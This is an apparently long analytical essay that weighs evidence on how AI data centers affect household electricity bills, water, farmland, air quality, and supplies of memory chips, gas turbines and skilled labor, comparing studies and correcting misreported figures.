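The independent market monitor that checks PJM's auctions for unfair pricing estimates that data center demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of four of them. Businesses and households share that cost, and some of it hasn't reached bills yet because the auctions cover future years.

Each auction covers one year, so the $29.4 billion averages about $7.35 billion a year. If households pay two-fifths of that, and PJM's 67 million people live in homes of 2.5 people on average, the cost is roughly $110 per household per year, or $9 a month. The figure will differ widely between utilities, because those that own power plants receive capacity payments that offset much of what they have to pay, while those that own none have to pass on the full price.

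*Data centers could lower power bills. Energy utilities won't* attributes higher figures to Pew, $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio, according to a repost of the article. Those amounts are close to the whole increase in the 2 kW example, so they may include causes other than data centers.

The share of the jump caused by data centers is debatable. Beer and colleagues studied the increase between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. They attributed about half of it to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to plant closures, changes in the auction rules and similar causes. Any such division is partly arbitrary. If a grid has a shortage because it gained a data center and lost a power plant, reversing either change would end the shortage, so nearly the whole price rise could be attributed to either one.

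According to Penn State, energy added more to PJM's wholesale costs than capacity did between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so the capacity auctions were also not the largest source of the increase.

### Who pays for the new lines

Data centers need substations and power lines as well as electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, examined utility filings in seven PJM states and found that utilities had passed at least $4.3 billion of data center connection costs to their customers in 2024, and another $3 billion in 2025.

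The Cornell study covered four large grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. It attributes $8.25 billion of 2025 grid costs to data centers. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38%, and other customers paid $5.13 billion.

The researchers blame formulas that split the cost of new lines among customers according to their past electricity use. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines for a data center that will open next year, and households used 45% of the utility's electricity last year. Households would pay $45 million and the data center would pay nothing, because it has not used any electricity yet. The data center's share grows after it has run for a while, but by then the utility may be building lines for another data center.

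CBS News reports from the same study that households caused just under $3.5 billion of grid spending in 2025, but utilities billed them more than $16 billion. Other customers paid $5.13 billion of the costs that data centers caused. Even if households had paid all of that, it would explain less than half of the gap of about $12.5 billion.

Beer and colleagues are more favorable to data centers. They report that E3's study for Virginia's legislature found no sign that households or small businesses had subsidized data centers. Another E3 study, of Amazon sites in four utility territories, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. That surplus could reduce other customers' rates.

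In Virginia, E3 checked whether data centers had paid the costs that a utility's rules assign to them, while the Cornell team asked who caused the spending and whether the rules made them pay for it. A data center can pay its full share under the rules and still leave others worse off, either because the rules rely on past costs or because its demand raises the wholesale price for everyone. E3's evidence is also mostly historical, and Beer and colleagues accept that rapid demand growth creates a real risk of cost shifting. To reduce that risk, utilities have started to write large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large users. Seven technology companies also signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026.

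Grid costs may account for the smaller part of what data centers add to household electricity costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building 371 announced projects in Texas, with a total capacity of 38.9 GW, by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges 32%.

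The researchers also modeled two policy changes. When they allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents per kWh. When they excluded data centers from the group of customers who share transmission costs, it rose to 1.87 cents. In this model, households therefore save 0.23 cents per kWh when data centers help pay for the shared network, but that is less than the rise in wholesale prices. The result depends on companies building four times as much capacity as the Texas grid operator had approved to switch on by July 2026.

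### Which households pay most

Data centers can raise electricity costs for people in other states. The Cornell team found that households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania help pay for grid upgrades tied to data centers in Virginia, because PJM shares some transmission costs among its states. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest increases and also some of the lowest reported use of generative AI. In New York, which has fewer data centers, the researchers found no significant change in wholesale prices.

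They also found that rural and poorer households carry a heavier burden, but news reports disagree about how much heavier. CBS News says that some of these households faced cost increases 76% larger than those of urban residents. Kantra says instead that the share of rural households spending more than 6% of their income on energy rose by 76% more than the urban share. On that reading, if the urban share rose by 1 percentage point, the rural share rose by 1.76 points. The figure would then measure how many households crossed a threshold of hardship, not how much their bills rose.

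A small increase in the electricity bill matters more to a family with little money. An extra $10 a month is $120 a year, which is 0.4% of an income of $30,000 but 0.08% of an income of $150,000. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, about a third of American households already spend more than 5% of their income on electricity.

The Center also notes that residential bills rose about 27% from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 19% for businesses and industry, and partly blames the way utilities allocate costs. Data centers may not explain that difference, since Rana and his colleagues found that data centers raised industrial prices three times as much as residential prices.

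The Cornell researchers suggest that data centers use less electricity during just 22 peak hours a year. They estimate that this fairly cheap remedy could avoid much of the need for costly upgrades.

### Why the results differ

The estimates look less contradictory when converted to the same unit. The table assumes a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month and pays $160 for it.

| Source | Period | What it measures | Effect per month |
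|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Residential rates across states | $4 to $10 less |
| MIT CEEPR | 2010–2024 | Residential rates | $3 more |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, via Market Business News | 2020–2025 | Residential rates at 42 utilities | $1.70 more |
| Kay and colleagues | By 2025 | Wholesale energy, nationwide | $3 to $6 more |
| PJM's market monitor, via Tom's Guide | Four recent auctions | Capacity in PJM | About $9 more |
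| Zhou and colleagues | Projection for 2030 | Wholesale energy and transmission in Texas | $16 more |

The range for Kay and colleagues comes from converting their result into a monthly bill increase in two ways. If wholesale electricity costs $40 per MWh, a 6.9% increase adds $2.76 a month. The researchers' own shortcut, in the March version, treats energy as half the retail price, which gives a 3.5% increase in the bill, or about $5.50. But that half probably includes some costs of owning power plants that don't rise with the wholesale price.

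Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different periods. Until 2024, many utilities had spare capacity and data centers were smaller, so a new data center could lower rates by sharing the cost of existing equipment. PJM's high capacity prices and the sharp rise in retail prices came later. Watten and colleagues' result is evidence about the earlier period, and they don't claim it will continue to hold.

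The studies also measure different parts of the bill. Wholesale prices can rise while retail rates fall. In the example of the utility with $1,000 million of fixed costs, a 6.9% rise in wholesale prices increases the cost of energy from $40 to about $43 per MWh, but if the utility doesn't have to build anything, its average rate still falls from $140 to about $126. Kay and colleagues say in the March version that the effect on fixed costs could be positive or negative, and their wholesale price estimate excludes it.

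A comparison between states that share a grid also misses any increase they have in common. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states and found none that were statistically significant. But the highway plan was an extremely weak predictor in that test, scoring 0.6 when the usual minimum is 10, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The type of utility also matters. Households whose utility owns its power plants mostly pay what those plants cost to build and run, so a higher market price raises their bills slowly or not at all. In states where utilities buy from the market, such as Maryland and Ohio, households are exposed to both energy prices and capacity auction prices, so a national average is a poor guide to what happens there.

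### What a typical household pays

No study measures the full effect on household bills in 2026, and the estimates can't simply be added together. The wholesale studies leave out the savings from spreading fixed costs, and the retail-rate studies mostly cover years before the largest increases. Future costs could be much higher. Besides the $16 a month in the Texas model, *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that Virginia households could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation.

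For now, the evidence is consistent with data centers adding $2 to $6 a month for a typical American household with a $160 bill. Some households served by utilities with spare capacity probably pay a few dollars less than they would have without data centers. In PJM states where utilities buy their power from the market, a reasonable estimate is $10 to $20 more a month, because households there pay both higher capacity prices and higher energy prices.

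## Checking the resources the story names: water, farmland and air

Critch's story ends with people running out of arable land, drinking water and oxygen. Data centers occupy land and use water, and many of the power plants that supply them pollute the air. The national effect on all three resources is small so far, and the serious harm is local.

### How a data center uses water

Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, aquifer or pipe. Consumption is the part the user doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. A power plant that takes 1 million gallons from a river and puts back 990,000 has withdrawn 1 million gallons and consumed 10,000.

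Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the data center has to remove. Evaporative cooling uses water that carries heat away as it evaporates, which the World Bank compares to sweating. The water often comes from the public drinking supply. A closed-loop system instead pumps the same liquid through sealed pipes and uses fans or refrigeration to move the heat outdoors. It needs little new water after the first fill but usually uses more electricity.

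Evaporative cooling systems remove heat by evaporating water. Each liter that evaporates removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that sheds more heat this way loses more water. Operators also have to drain some of the remaining water regularly because minerals build up in it. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Noah Smith claims that data centers reuse the same water and lose only a little, which is a fair description of closed loops but not of evaporative systems.

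EPRI estimates that a 150 MW hyperscale data center could consume about 340,000 gallons of water a day. If the site runs at full power, that is 0.36 liters per kWh of electricity. Removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 1.5 liters per kWh, so such a site must shed most of its heat in other ways, such as by using outside air in cool weather.

EPRI's figures for home water use work out to about 82 gallons per person per day, so the site uses as much water as 4,100 people, or 1,650 households of 2.5 people. That comparison understates the site's impact, because most household water goes down a drain to a treatment plant and often back to a river. If households consumed only a quarter of the water they use, the site would consume as much as 6,600 households.

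Crops are a better comparison, since they also lose most of their water to the air. Andy Masley, in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, equates 150 million gallons a day with the water used by 260 square miles of irrigated corn. That is about 900 gallons per acre per day, averaged over the year, so the 150 MW site uses as much water as 380 acres of corn.

Power plants use water too. EESI's *Data Centers and Water Consumption* explains that fossil fuel plants boil water to drive turbines, and that their withdrawals strain supplies most in summer, when rivers are low and electricity demand is high. Masley cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that generating an average American kilowatt-hour takes 4.35 liters of water.

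Switching the 150 MW site to a closed loop would save up to 0.36 liters of water per kWh on site. But if the new system used 8% more electricity, power plants would consume about that much extra water. This assumes that power plants consume 4.35 liters per kWh, which Masley thinks is too high. Masley prefers 2 liters, which raises the break-even point to 18%. A dry town may still gain from the switch when total consumption rises, because the power plant may draw on a different river.

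Pinheiro Privette, in *AI and Water*, also counts the water used to make the hardware. Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with very pure water. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so American totals don't include this water.

### National and world totals

The most widely used American estimate of data centers' water use comes from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), published by the Berkeley laboratory. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, reports its finding that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that power plants consumed another 211 billion gallons to supply them with electricity. On-site consumption had roughly tripled since 2014, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem*.

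| US water consumption | Gallons per day | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, on site (2023) | 48 million | 0.04% |
| Power plants, to supply data centers (2023) | 578 million | 0.44% |
| Irrigated corn | about 15 billion | 11% |
| All uses | about 132 billion | 100% |

The table uses Masley's figures for corn and for all uses. American homes use about 28 billion gallons of water a day at EPRI's rate, though they return most of it.

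Masley puts data centers' share of national water consumption at 0.2%, including power plants, while the Berkeley figures imply almost 0.5%. They differ because they assume different amounts of water are needed to generate electricity. ITIF suspects the Berkeley estimate needs adjusting because it leaves out power from companies' own plants and purchase contracts, which may include more wind and solar. Wind and solar need much less water, but a contract with a solar farm saves water only if the farm would not have sold the same electricity to someone else.

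These totals are for 2023, before most of the buildout. Masley cites forecasts that data centers' electricity use could triple by 2030. If all their water use tripled too, it would equal about 1.4% of present national water consumption, based on the Berkeley figures. That would be a noticeable new demand, but still far less than irrigated corn uses.

Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst* estimates that data centers worldwide consumed 222 billion liters of water for cooling in 2025. The consulting firm's central forecast for 2030 is 644 billion liters, but aggressive water saving could hold the figure to 388 billion. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion liters of fresh water a year, about 70% of it for agriculture and a little over a tenth for households. The central forecast for 2030 is less than 0.02% of total annual withdrawals.

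### The water of 1.3 billion people

A much larger number made headlines in June 2026, when UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release, announced that AI's water use would match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030. The number comes from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UN University's water institute.

Aczel and colleagues start with a projection that data centers will use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. They multiply it by the world average of about 10 liters of water per kilowatt-hour generated and get 9.3 trillion liters. They then divide by 20 liters per person per day, a minimum for basic domestic needs, which gives nearly 1.3 billion people. At the rate Americans use water at home, the same water would supply about 82 million people.

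The 9.3 trillion liters covers all data centers, not only the ones that run AI. Aczel and colleagues assume that AI will use 40% of data centers' electricity, which puts its share at 3.7 trillion liters, enough for the basic needs of about 500 million people. The press release attributed the whole amount to AI. NDTV then linked it to data-center cooling, although the calculation includes only the water used to generate electricity. *Is the AI water panic real?* (Scrimgeour, 2026), which criticizes the report, also mismatched the figures, pairing the 3.7 trillion liters for AI with the 1.3 billion people whose needs the full 9.3 trillion would meet.

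Using the world average also overstates the total, because nearly half of the world's data centers are in the United States. According to Aczel and colleagues, American electricity takes at least 43% less water per kilowatt-hour than the world average. If half of the 945 TWh came from American power plants and the rest took the world-average amount of water, the total would fall to 7.3 trillion liters or less. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI* (2026), the researcher Alfonso Valencia also warned that the projections depend on critical assumptions about efficiency and the electricity mix.

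The report's world average seems to count water that evaporates, including from reservoirs. Scrimgeour, who works at a New Zealand think tank, objects that the report counts water that flows through hydroelectric dams and continues downstream, but the average is too low for that. A dam with a 100-meter drop passes about 4,000 liters through its turbines for every kilowatt-hour, so counting that flow would push the average far above 10 liters. He does make a good point that closing a data center wouldn't save the water that evaporates from reservoirs, because a full reservoir loses about the same amount whoever buys the electricity.

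Masley's figures and the UN's seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. His smallest figure, 0.008% of American freshwater consumption, covers only AI's share of the water used inside American data centers in 2023. The UN's figure of 9.3 trillion liters covers the water used to supply electricity to every data center in the world in 2030. That is about 0.2% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide. It would be a larger share of the water people consume, since they return much of what they withdraw, but Masley is right that the amounts are small compared with what farming uses.

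### Places where water is already short

Scrimgeour also points out that extra water in a Swedish reservoir does nothing for a poor household in Africa. National averages can be falsely reassuring for the same reason, because a wet state doesn't help a town with a dry reservoir a thousand miles away. Omaar and Pasricha (2026) argue in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that the harm depends on where a data center withdraws water and whether it returns that water in a way that sustains the local supply.

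Microsoft's data centers at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million liters of water in 2021, during what Aczel and colleagues describe as a severe drought. Earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million liters, and local farmers have opposed the site ever since. That much water a year would irrigate only about 70 acres of corn, but the farmers still had reason to object, because the data centers used more than four times what planners had expected when water was scarce.

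Evidence from other countries is often less precise. Aczel and colleagues say that data centers in Querétaro, Mexico, are adding to the pressure on communities already short of water, but they don't say how much water the centers use. UNRIC also cites a planned data center in Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data center hadn't been built, so it can't have caused the shortage, though it could have made a later one worse.

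The architect Marina Otero Verzier worked with residents of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, Chile. She says in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* that data centers there, including one of Google's, have taken cooling water from local wetlands and affected the whole ecosystem. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that a data center in the Santiago area could need over a thousand times as much water as the entire local population. That claim became famous because it was wrong. WIRED (2025) reports that a unit error inflated the figure about a thousandfold, and Scrimgeour traces the error to a government report that confused liters with cubic meters. The corrected amount could still be a large new demand on one town.

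A water permit, like a request for a grid connection, sets an upper limit, so treating it as a measure of actual use can mislead. Google's permit for its site in Mesa, Arizona, allows 5.5 million cubic meters of water a year, according to Aczel and colleagues. That is about 1.45 billion gallons, 60% more than the 905 million gallons that Masley's source estimated for all the state's data centers in 2025. Masley compares the 905 million gallons with the 29 billion that golf courses use each year in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and Mesa.

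Masley found only one American county where data centers seem to have helped raise water costs. In Newton County, Georgia, the water authority listed Meta's second campus among its reasons for speeding up construction. Meta uses only about 2% of the county's water, and other industrial users and inflation also contributed to the higher costs. He argues that in other places a large customer can lower costs for everyone by sharing the fixed cost of pipes and treatment plants, as a new electricity user sometimes does.

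Some homes near the Georgia site also lost their tap water. Masley blames sediment from construction and doesn't count the case against AI, because any large building could have done the same. That is a good reason not to blame cooling, but if construction caused the sediment, the loss still counts under the displacement test, because the neighbors would have kept their water without the data center.

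Water therefore meets the rivalry test in dry regions and on small supply systems, especially during a drought. There is some evidence of displacement in Newton County, but none that Americans in general have less water or pay more for it. The power plants that supply data centers may strain water supplies over a wider area. Kirsten James of the investor network Ceres says in Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* that much of the electricity comes from areas exposed to drought and water stress.

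Poor disclosure makes local harm harder to find. Civil Beat's *Data Centers Consume Massive Amounts Of Water* (2025) reports that Google publishes a water figure for each data center, while Meta gives only a total for all of its sites. Microsoft reports water use for its whole business, and Amazon's sustainability reports don't disclose how much water it uses. Residents can't tell from a company total whether their local data center uses more water in dry months.

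### Farmland and housing

Land always meets the rivalry test, since a field can't hold both wheat and a data center, but data centers take up little of it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Masley calculates that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024, which is 77 times all the data center property there will be in 2028. Colorado covers about 66.6 million acres, so data centers would occupy roughly 865,000. Even if every data center stood on former farmland, together they would have taken about 0.1% of the country's roughly 880 million acres of farmland, or about as much as farmers sold every four months between 2000 and 2024.

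Masley adds that farmers grew more food than ever on the land they kept. This shows that the country can lose far more farmland than data centers will need without running short of food. The lost land may still have been useful, because better seeds and machinery could have raised output further with more land.

The largest projects can still transform a valley. Stratos, announced in April 2026, would put about 60 buildings on a 40,000-acre (62.5-square-mile) parcel in Box Elder County, Utah. Harvard Design Magazine reports that the project would use an estimated 9 GW at full capacity, twice as much electricity as Utah uses now. The parcel's area equals about 0.005% of the country's farmland. If each building were the size of 20 football fields, the buildings would cover about 1,600 acres, or 4% of the parcel.

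Generating electricity for data centers may take more land than the data centers themselves. Aczel and colleagues estimate that this electricity will have a land footprint of over 14,500 square kilometers (about 3.6 million acres) worldwide in 2030, including land for power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction. The footprint depends heavily on the energy source. Replacing coal with bioenergy, which includes burning crops and wood, cuts carbon emissions by 72% on average, but it takes about 100 times as much land and over 30 times as much water. Growing crops to power a data center could therefore compete with food production far more than the data center's buildings do.

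Developers can easily outbid farmers for land. In Masley's example, a company pays ten times the agricultural value for a hay field in Loudoun County, Virginia. Suppose a $10 billion data center needs 500 acres worth $10,000 an acre as farmland. At ten times that price, the land costs $50 million, or 0.5% of the project, so the developer has little reason to look for cheaper land. The sale is very good for a farmer who owns the field but hurts one who rents it or hoped to buy it.

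That displaces the tenant, but the price of one expensive field is weak evidence about farmland prices across the country, because sites near power lines and fiber-optic cables are worth much more to a data center than ordinary fields are. In some places, the buildout may harm housing more than farming. The rise in rents in Abilene, Texas, probably has more to do with construction workers needing housing than with the land under the campus.

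### Air pollution and health

Data centers do not threaten the oxygen in Critch's ending. Aczel and colleagues project that generating electricity for data centers will emit the equivalent of 399 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2030. Even if all of it came from burning natural gas, which uses about 1.5 tons of oxygen for each ton of carbon dioxide, the power plants would use about 580 million tons of oxygen a year. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tons. At that rate, using up 1% of it would take about 20,000 years, even if plants and algae replaced none.

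Clean air is different, because people who live near a gas turbine or downwind of a coal plant breathe some of what it emits. In South Memphis, Tennessee, xAI couldn't get enough electricity from the grid for its data center, so it brought in gas turbines. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told Harvard Design Magazine that the turbines emit large amounts of nitrogen oxides, greenhouse gases and formaldehyde. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, and formaldehyde can cause cancer.

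Crawford noted that the site is in a historically Black community that already had very high rates of childhood asthma. The turbines can't have caused asthma that predates them, but new pollution is more dangerous where many children already have the disease. Crawford is a critic of the industry, and she gave no air measurements, count of new illnesses or comparison with similar neighborhoods.

Older power plants can add to pollution over a much wider area. Aczel and colleagues report that the Clover coal plant in Virginia will stay open until 2045, later than planned, as data centers increase demand for electricity, and they describe this as part of a wider pattern. The buildout is responsible only for the pollution from the extra years, and for only part of that if the owners had other reasons to keep the plant open.

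Clean air around these plants therefore meets the rivalry test, and it probably meets the displacement test too, although the evidence from Memphis doesn't show how large the loss is. Nobody sells air the way landowners sell fields, so a company can pollute it for free unless a regulator stops or charges it.

Researchers usually estimate the health cost of pollution in stages. They work out what a plant emits, use a weather model to follow it downwind, and estimate how much more pollution people breathe. They then use studies of illness and death to predict the harm and put a dollar value on it.

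Suppose a group of turbines raises the average level of fine particles by 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter for 1 million people, about 9,000 of whom die each year from all causes. If an increase of 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 6%, an increase of 0.05 raises it by 0.03%, or 2.7 deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the cost is $27 million a year, not counting asthma attacks and hospital visits.

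Critics can challenge every stage of such an estimate. Using the emissions a permit allows overstates the cost when the turbines run only part of the time. The calculation also assumes that a tiny increase in pollution does proportionate harm, which is hard to confirm because the effect is so small next to other causes of death. The $10 million figure is a judgment about what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, so a different figure would change the total even if the health effects were the same.

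Without its own turbines, the data center might have bought electricity from a distant gas plant, and the people near that plant would have breathed the pollution instead. Subtracting the cost of the harm they avoided from the $27 million gives the net cost to the country, which could be much smaller, though the people who live next to the turbines would still suffer the same harm.

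## Checking for shortages of chips, power equipment and skilled workers

Data centers also compete for manufactured goods and skilled workers. Factories can expand and people can learn a trade, so these shortages may eventually end, but they can do harm until then. The clearest case is computer memory, where AI companies' orders have helped push up the prices of ordinary phones and laptops, and the cheapest phones are disappearing from shops.

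### What to look for

A higher price or a longer wait shows competition, but it meets the displacement test only if the buildout made someone pay more or go without. Suppose the wait for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, grows from one year to three. A utility that plans ahead can order two years earlier, with little harm. But if the utility has to keep a new apartment building waiting for power, the residents move in two years late.

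Looking at price and quantity together can help explain why buyers are purchasing less. If people lose interest in phones, phone makers buy less memory and its price tends to fall. If the price rises while phone makers buy less, it's more likely that suppliers have less to sell them.

### How memory became scarce

Phones and computers need two main kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds the data a device is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips so that the processor can read them very quickly. According to the market research firm IDC (2025), the big memory makers shifted production to HBM and server memory instead of expanding the supply of ordinary chips. DQ India's *Global memory shortage crisis*, which republishes IDC's analysis, calls this a zero-sum game, because a silicon wafer used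 for HBM cannot be used for phone memory. That is true while factories are full, but not once the makers build more.

Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and were forecast to rise another 90–95% in the next quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, average DRAM prices rose another 47% and average NAND prices rose 63%, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). If the first-quarter forecast was right, DRAM that cost $10 in September 2025 cost about $42 by June 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* points to a similar increase. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier on only about 4% more shipments, so the average price had risen about 4.5-fold.

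AI demand is probably the main cause of the rise in DRAM prices, because manufacturers would have had less power to raise them without AI orders. But IDC (2026) also blames producers for deliberately limiting supply to protect their profits. This is easier because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together earn about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were still restricting shipments.

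Data centers pay the higher prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The second figure looks high, since all servers and networking equipment recently made up only about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. But if memory's share comes close to that, part of the growth in these companies' budgets reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Much of the money becomes profit for the chipmakers. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80%, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

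### What it does to phones and computers

Phone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table uses IDC's December forecasts, as reported by Mediasat. The 2025 phone price and PC total are calculated from the percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
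| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

A shortage of memory seems to explain much of the fall in phone shipments. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped less phone memory in the third quarter even though its contract price rose. This suggests that supply was limited. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that memory makers are still moving capacity to servers, which leaves phone makers with tight allocations.

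The increase in the average price overstates how much more a given phone costs, because the average also rises when cheap phones disappear. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025, the rest must have averaged about $690. At those prices, the mix of phones that IDC expects in 2027 would average about $584, so the change in mix would account for more than half of the increase from $455 to $682. The true share is probably smaller, since some phones leave the under-$200 group only because their prices have risen.

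A $300 phone might have $180 of parts, including $30 of memory. IDC puts memory at 15–20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone, according to *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. In February, the research firm Gartner predicted that combined DRAM and storage prices would rise 130% by the end of 2026, which would add $39, or 13% of the phone's price. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) put the increase in memory costs at over 300% in a year, which would add at least $90, or 30%. IDC now assumes that the major brands will raise prices by 10–30%. Manufacturers can also keep the old price and install less memory.

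Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports that Gartner expected PC prices to rise 17%, which would add $119 to a $700 laptop. IDC later forecast a 27.8% rise in average consumer PC prices in the fourth quarter. That would add $195 to the same laptop, though the average may also reflect a shift to more expensive models.

Falling shipments don't measure how many people have no phone or computer, because many keep using an old one. Gartner expected consumers to use their PCs 20% longer. The forecasts are also uncertain. IDC predicted in August that phone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026, and revised this to 14% in December. For 2027, Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a fall of 6%, about half the fall IDC predicts.

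### Gas turbines and transformers

Gas power plants use turbines to generate electricity. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have taken roughly 90% of orders for large gas turbines since 2015, according to IEEFA's *Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges* (2025). *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had a backlog of that size and was taking reservations for 2031. By December it was selling places for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, in 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive.

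Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, up from about $200 in 2019. For a 500 MW plant, that raises the turbine cost from about $100 million to $300 million. The figure of $2,400 per kilowatt that people also quote appears to be for a whole plant, which is consistent with turbines making up 20–30% of the cost of an efficient gas plant.

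Data centers cause only part of the turbine queue. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that data center operators make up 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, while AlgeriaTech says data centers account for about 20% of the company's backlog. Either figure could understate their influence, since utilities also buy turbines to supply data centers. EPRI doesn't estimate the size of the supply gap because the purpose of an order is often unclear, according to Utility Dive's *5-year waits and rising costs*. Coal plant closures and parts shortages have also lengthened the queue.

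Some of the buyers who pay more are ordinary utilities. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* reports that two Kentucky utilities paid GE Vernova $25 million just to reserve a turbine for a plant due to open in 2030. Existing plants can face delays too. IEEFA says that some customers have waited 350 days for an overhaul that normally takes 120, and that small operators are especially exposed because manufacturers may serve their largest customers first. A plant out of service for an extra 230 days could easily miss the summer peak.

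Evidence from poorer countries is less clear. IEEFA expected Vietnam to miss its 2030 gas-power targets by 25.2 GW, and the Philippines to open no more plants this decade that burn imported liquefied natural gas. But projects in both countries also face regulatory and financing problems. According to The Investor's *Surging demand for gas turbines tightens supply chains, extends lead times*, the developer of a $2.56 billion plant in northern Vietnam asked for a two-year delay because it couldn't get turbines, but it also hadn't arranged the loans it needed to sign a turbine contract. The plant might have been late even if turbines had been available sooner. IEEFA also argues that the delays give both countries more time to build cheap renewable power and batteries, so households won't necessarily go without electricity if gas plants aren't built.

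Prices for grid equipment have risen less steeply. GE Vernova expects prices on its new orders for such equipment to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. That category covers much more than transformers, and a price index may not reflect long waits. The large transformers in a data center's substation are different products from the small ones that serve a clinic or a street of houses, though both need copper, special steel and trained workers. Proving that data centers delayed a hospital therefore takes more than a long wait for large transformers. It requires evidence that a hospital's order was late because the factory used its materials or workers for data center orders.

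### Electricians and housebuilding

Where electricians are already fully employed, a data center that hires them takes them away from other work, such as wiring houses, so skilled labor meets the rivalry test. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, and the total grows slowly because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. The supply in one city can grow much faster, because electricians can move there or work overtime. A wage rise also differs from a loss of water or clean air because it benefits the electricians.

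Suppose electricians' pay accounts for $10,000 of the price of a $400,000 house. If data centers push that pay up by 20%, the house costs $2,000 more, or 0.5%. A delay could cost just as much, because a builder who owes $300,000 at 8% interest pays $2,000 for each month the house waits for an electrician.

A national fall in homebuilding wouldn't prove that data centers had caused such costs or delays, because homebuilding also depends on interest rates, land prices and permits. Researchers would need to compare wages, vacancies and housing starts near large data centers with those in similar towns without them. Abilene's higher rents don't show that builders there lost workers to the data center. The claim that data centers have reduced homebuilding across the country remains unproven.

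### Whether new supply will end the shortages

Economists expect high prices to attract new supply, and that is happening. Samsung plans to open another memory factory at Pyeongtaek in South Korea by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a new plant in Hiroshima, Japan, in 2028. GE Vernova plans to produce 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030. Mitsubishi plans to double its turbine capacity, and Siemens Energy now runs key factories around the clock. But only a few suppliers can make turbine blades from single metal crystals at scale, which limits how fast turbine makers can expand.

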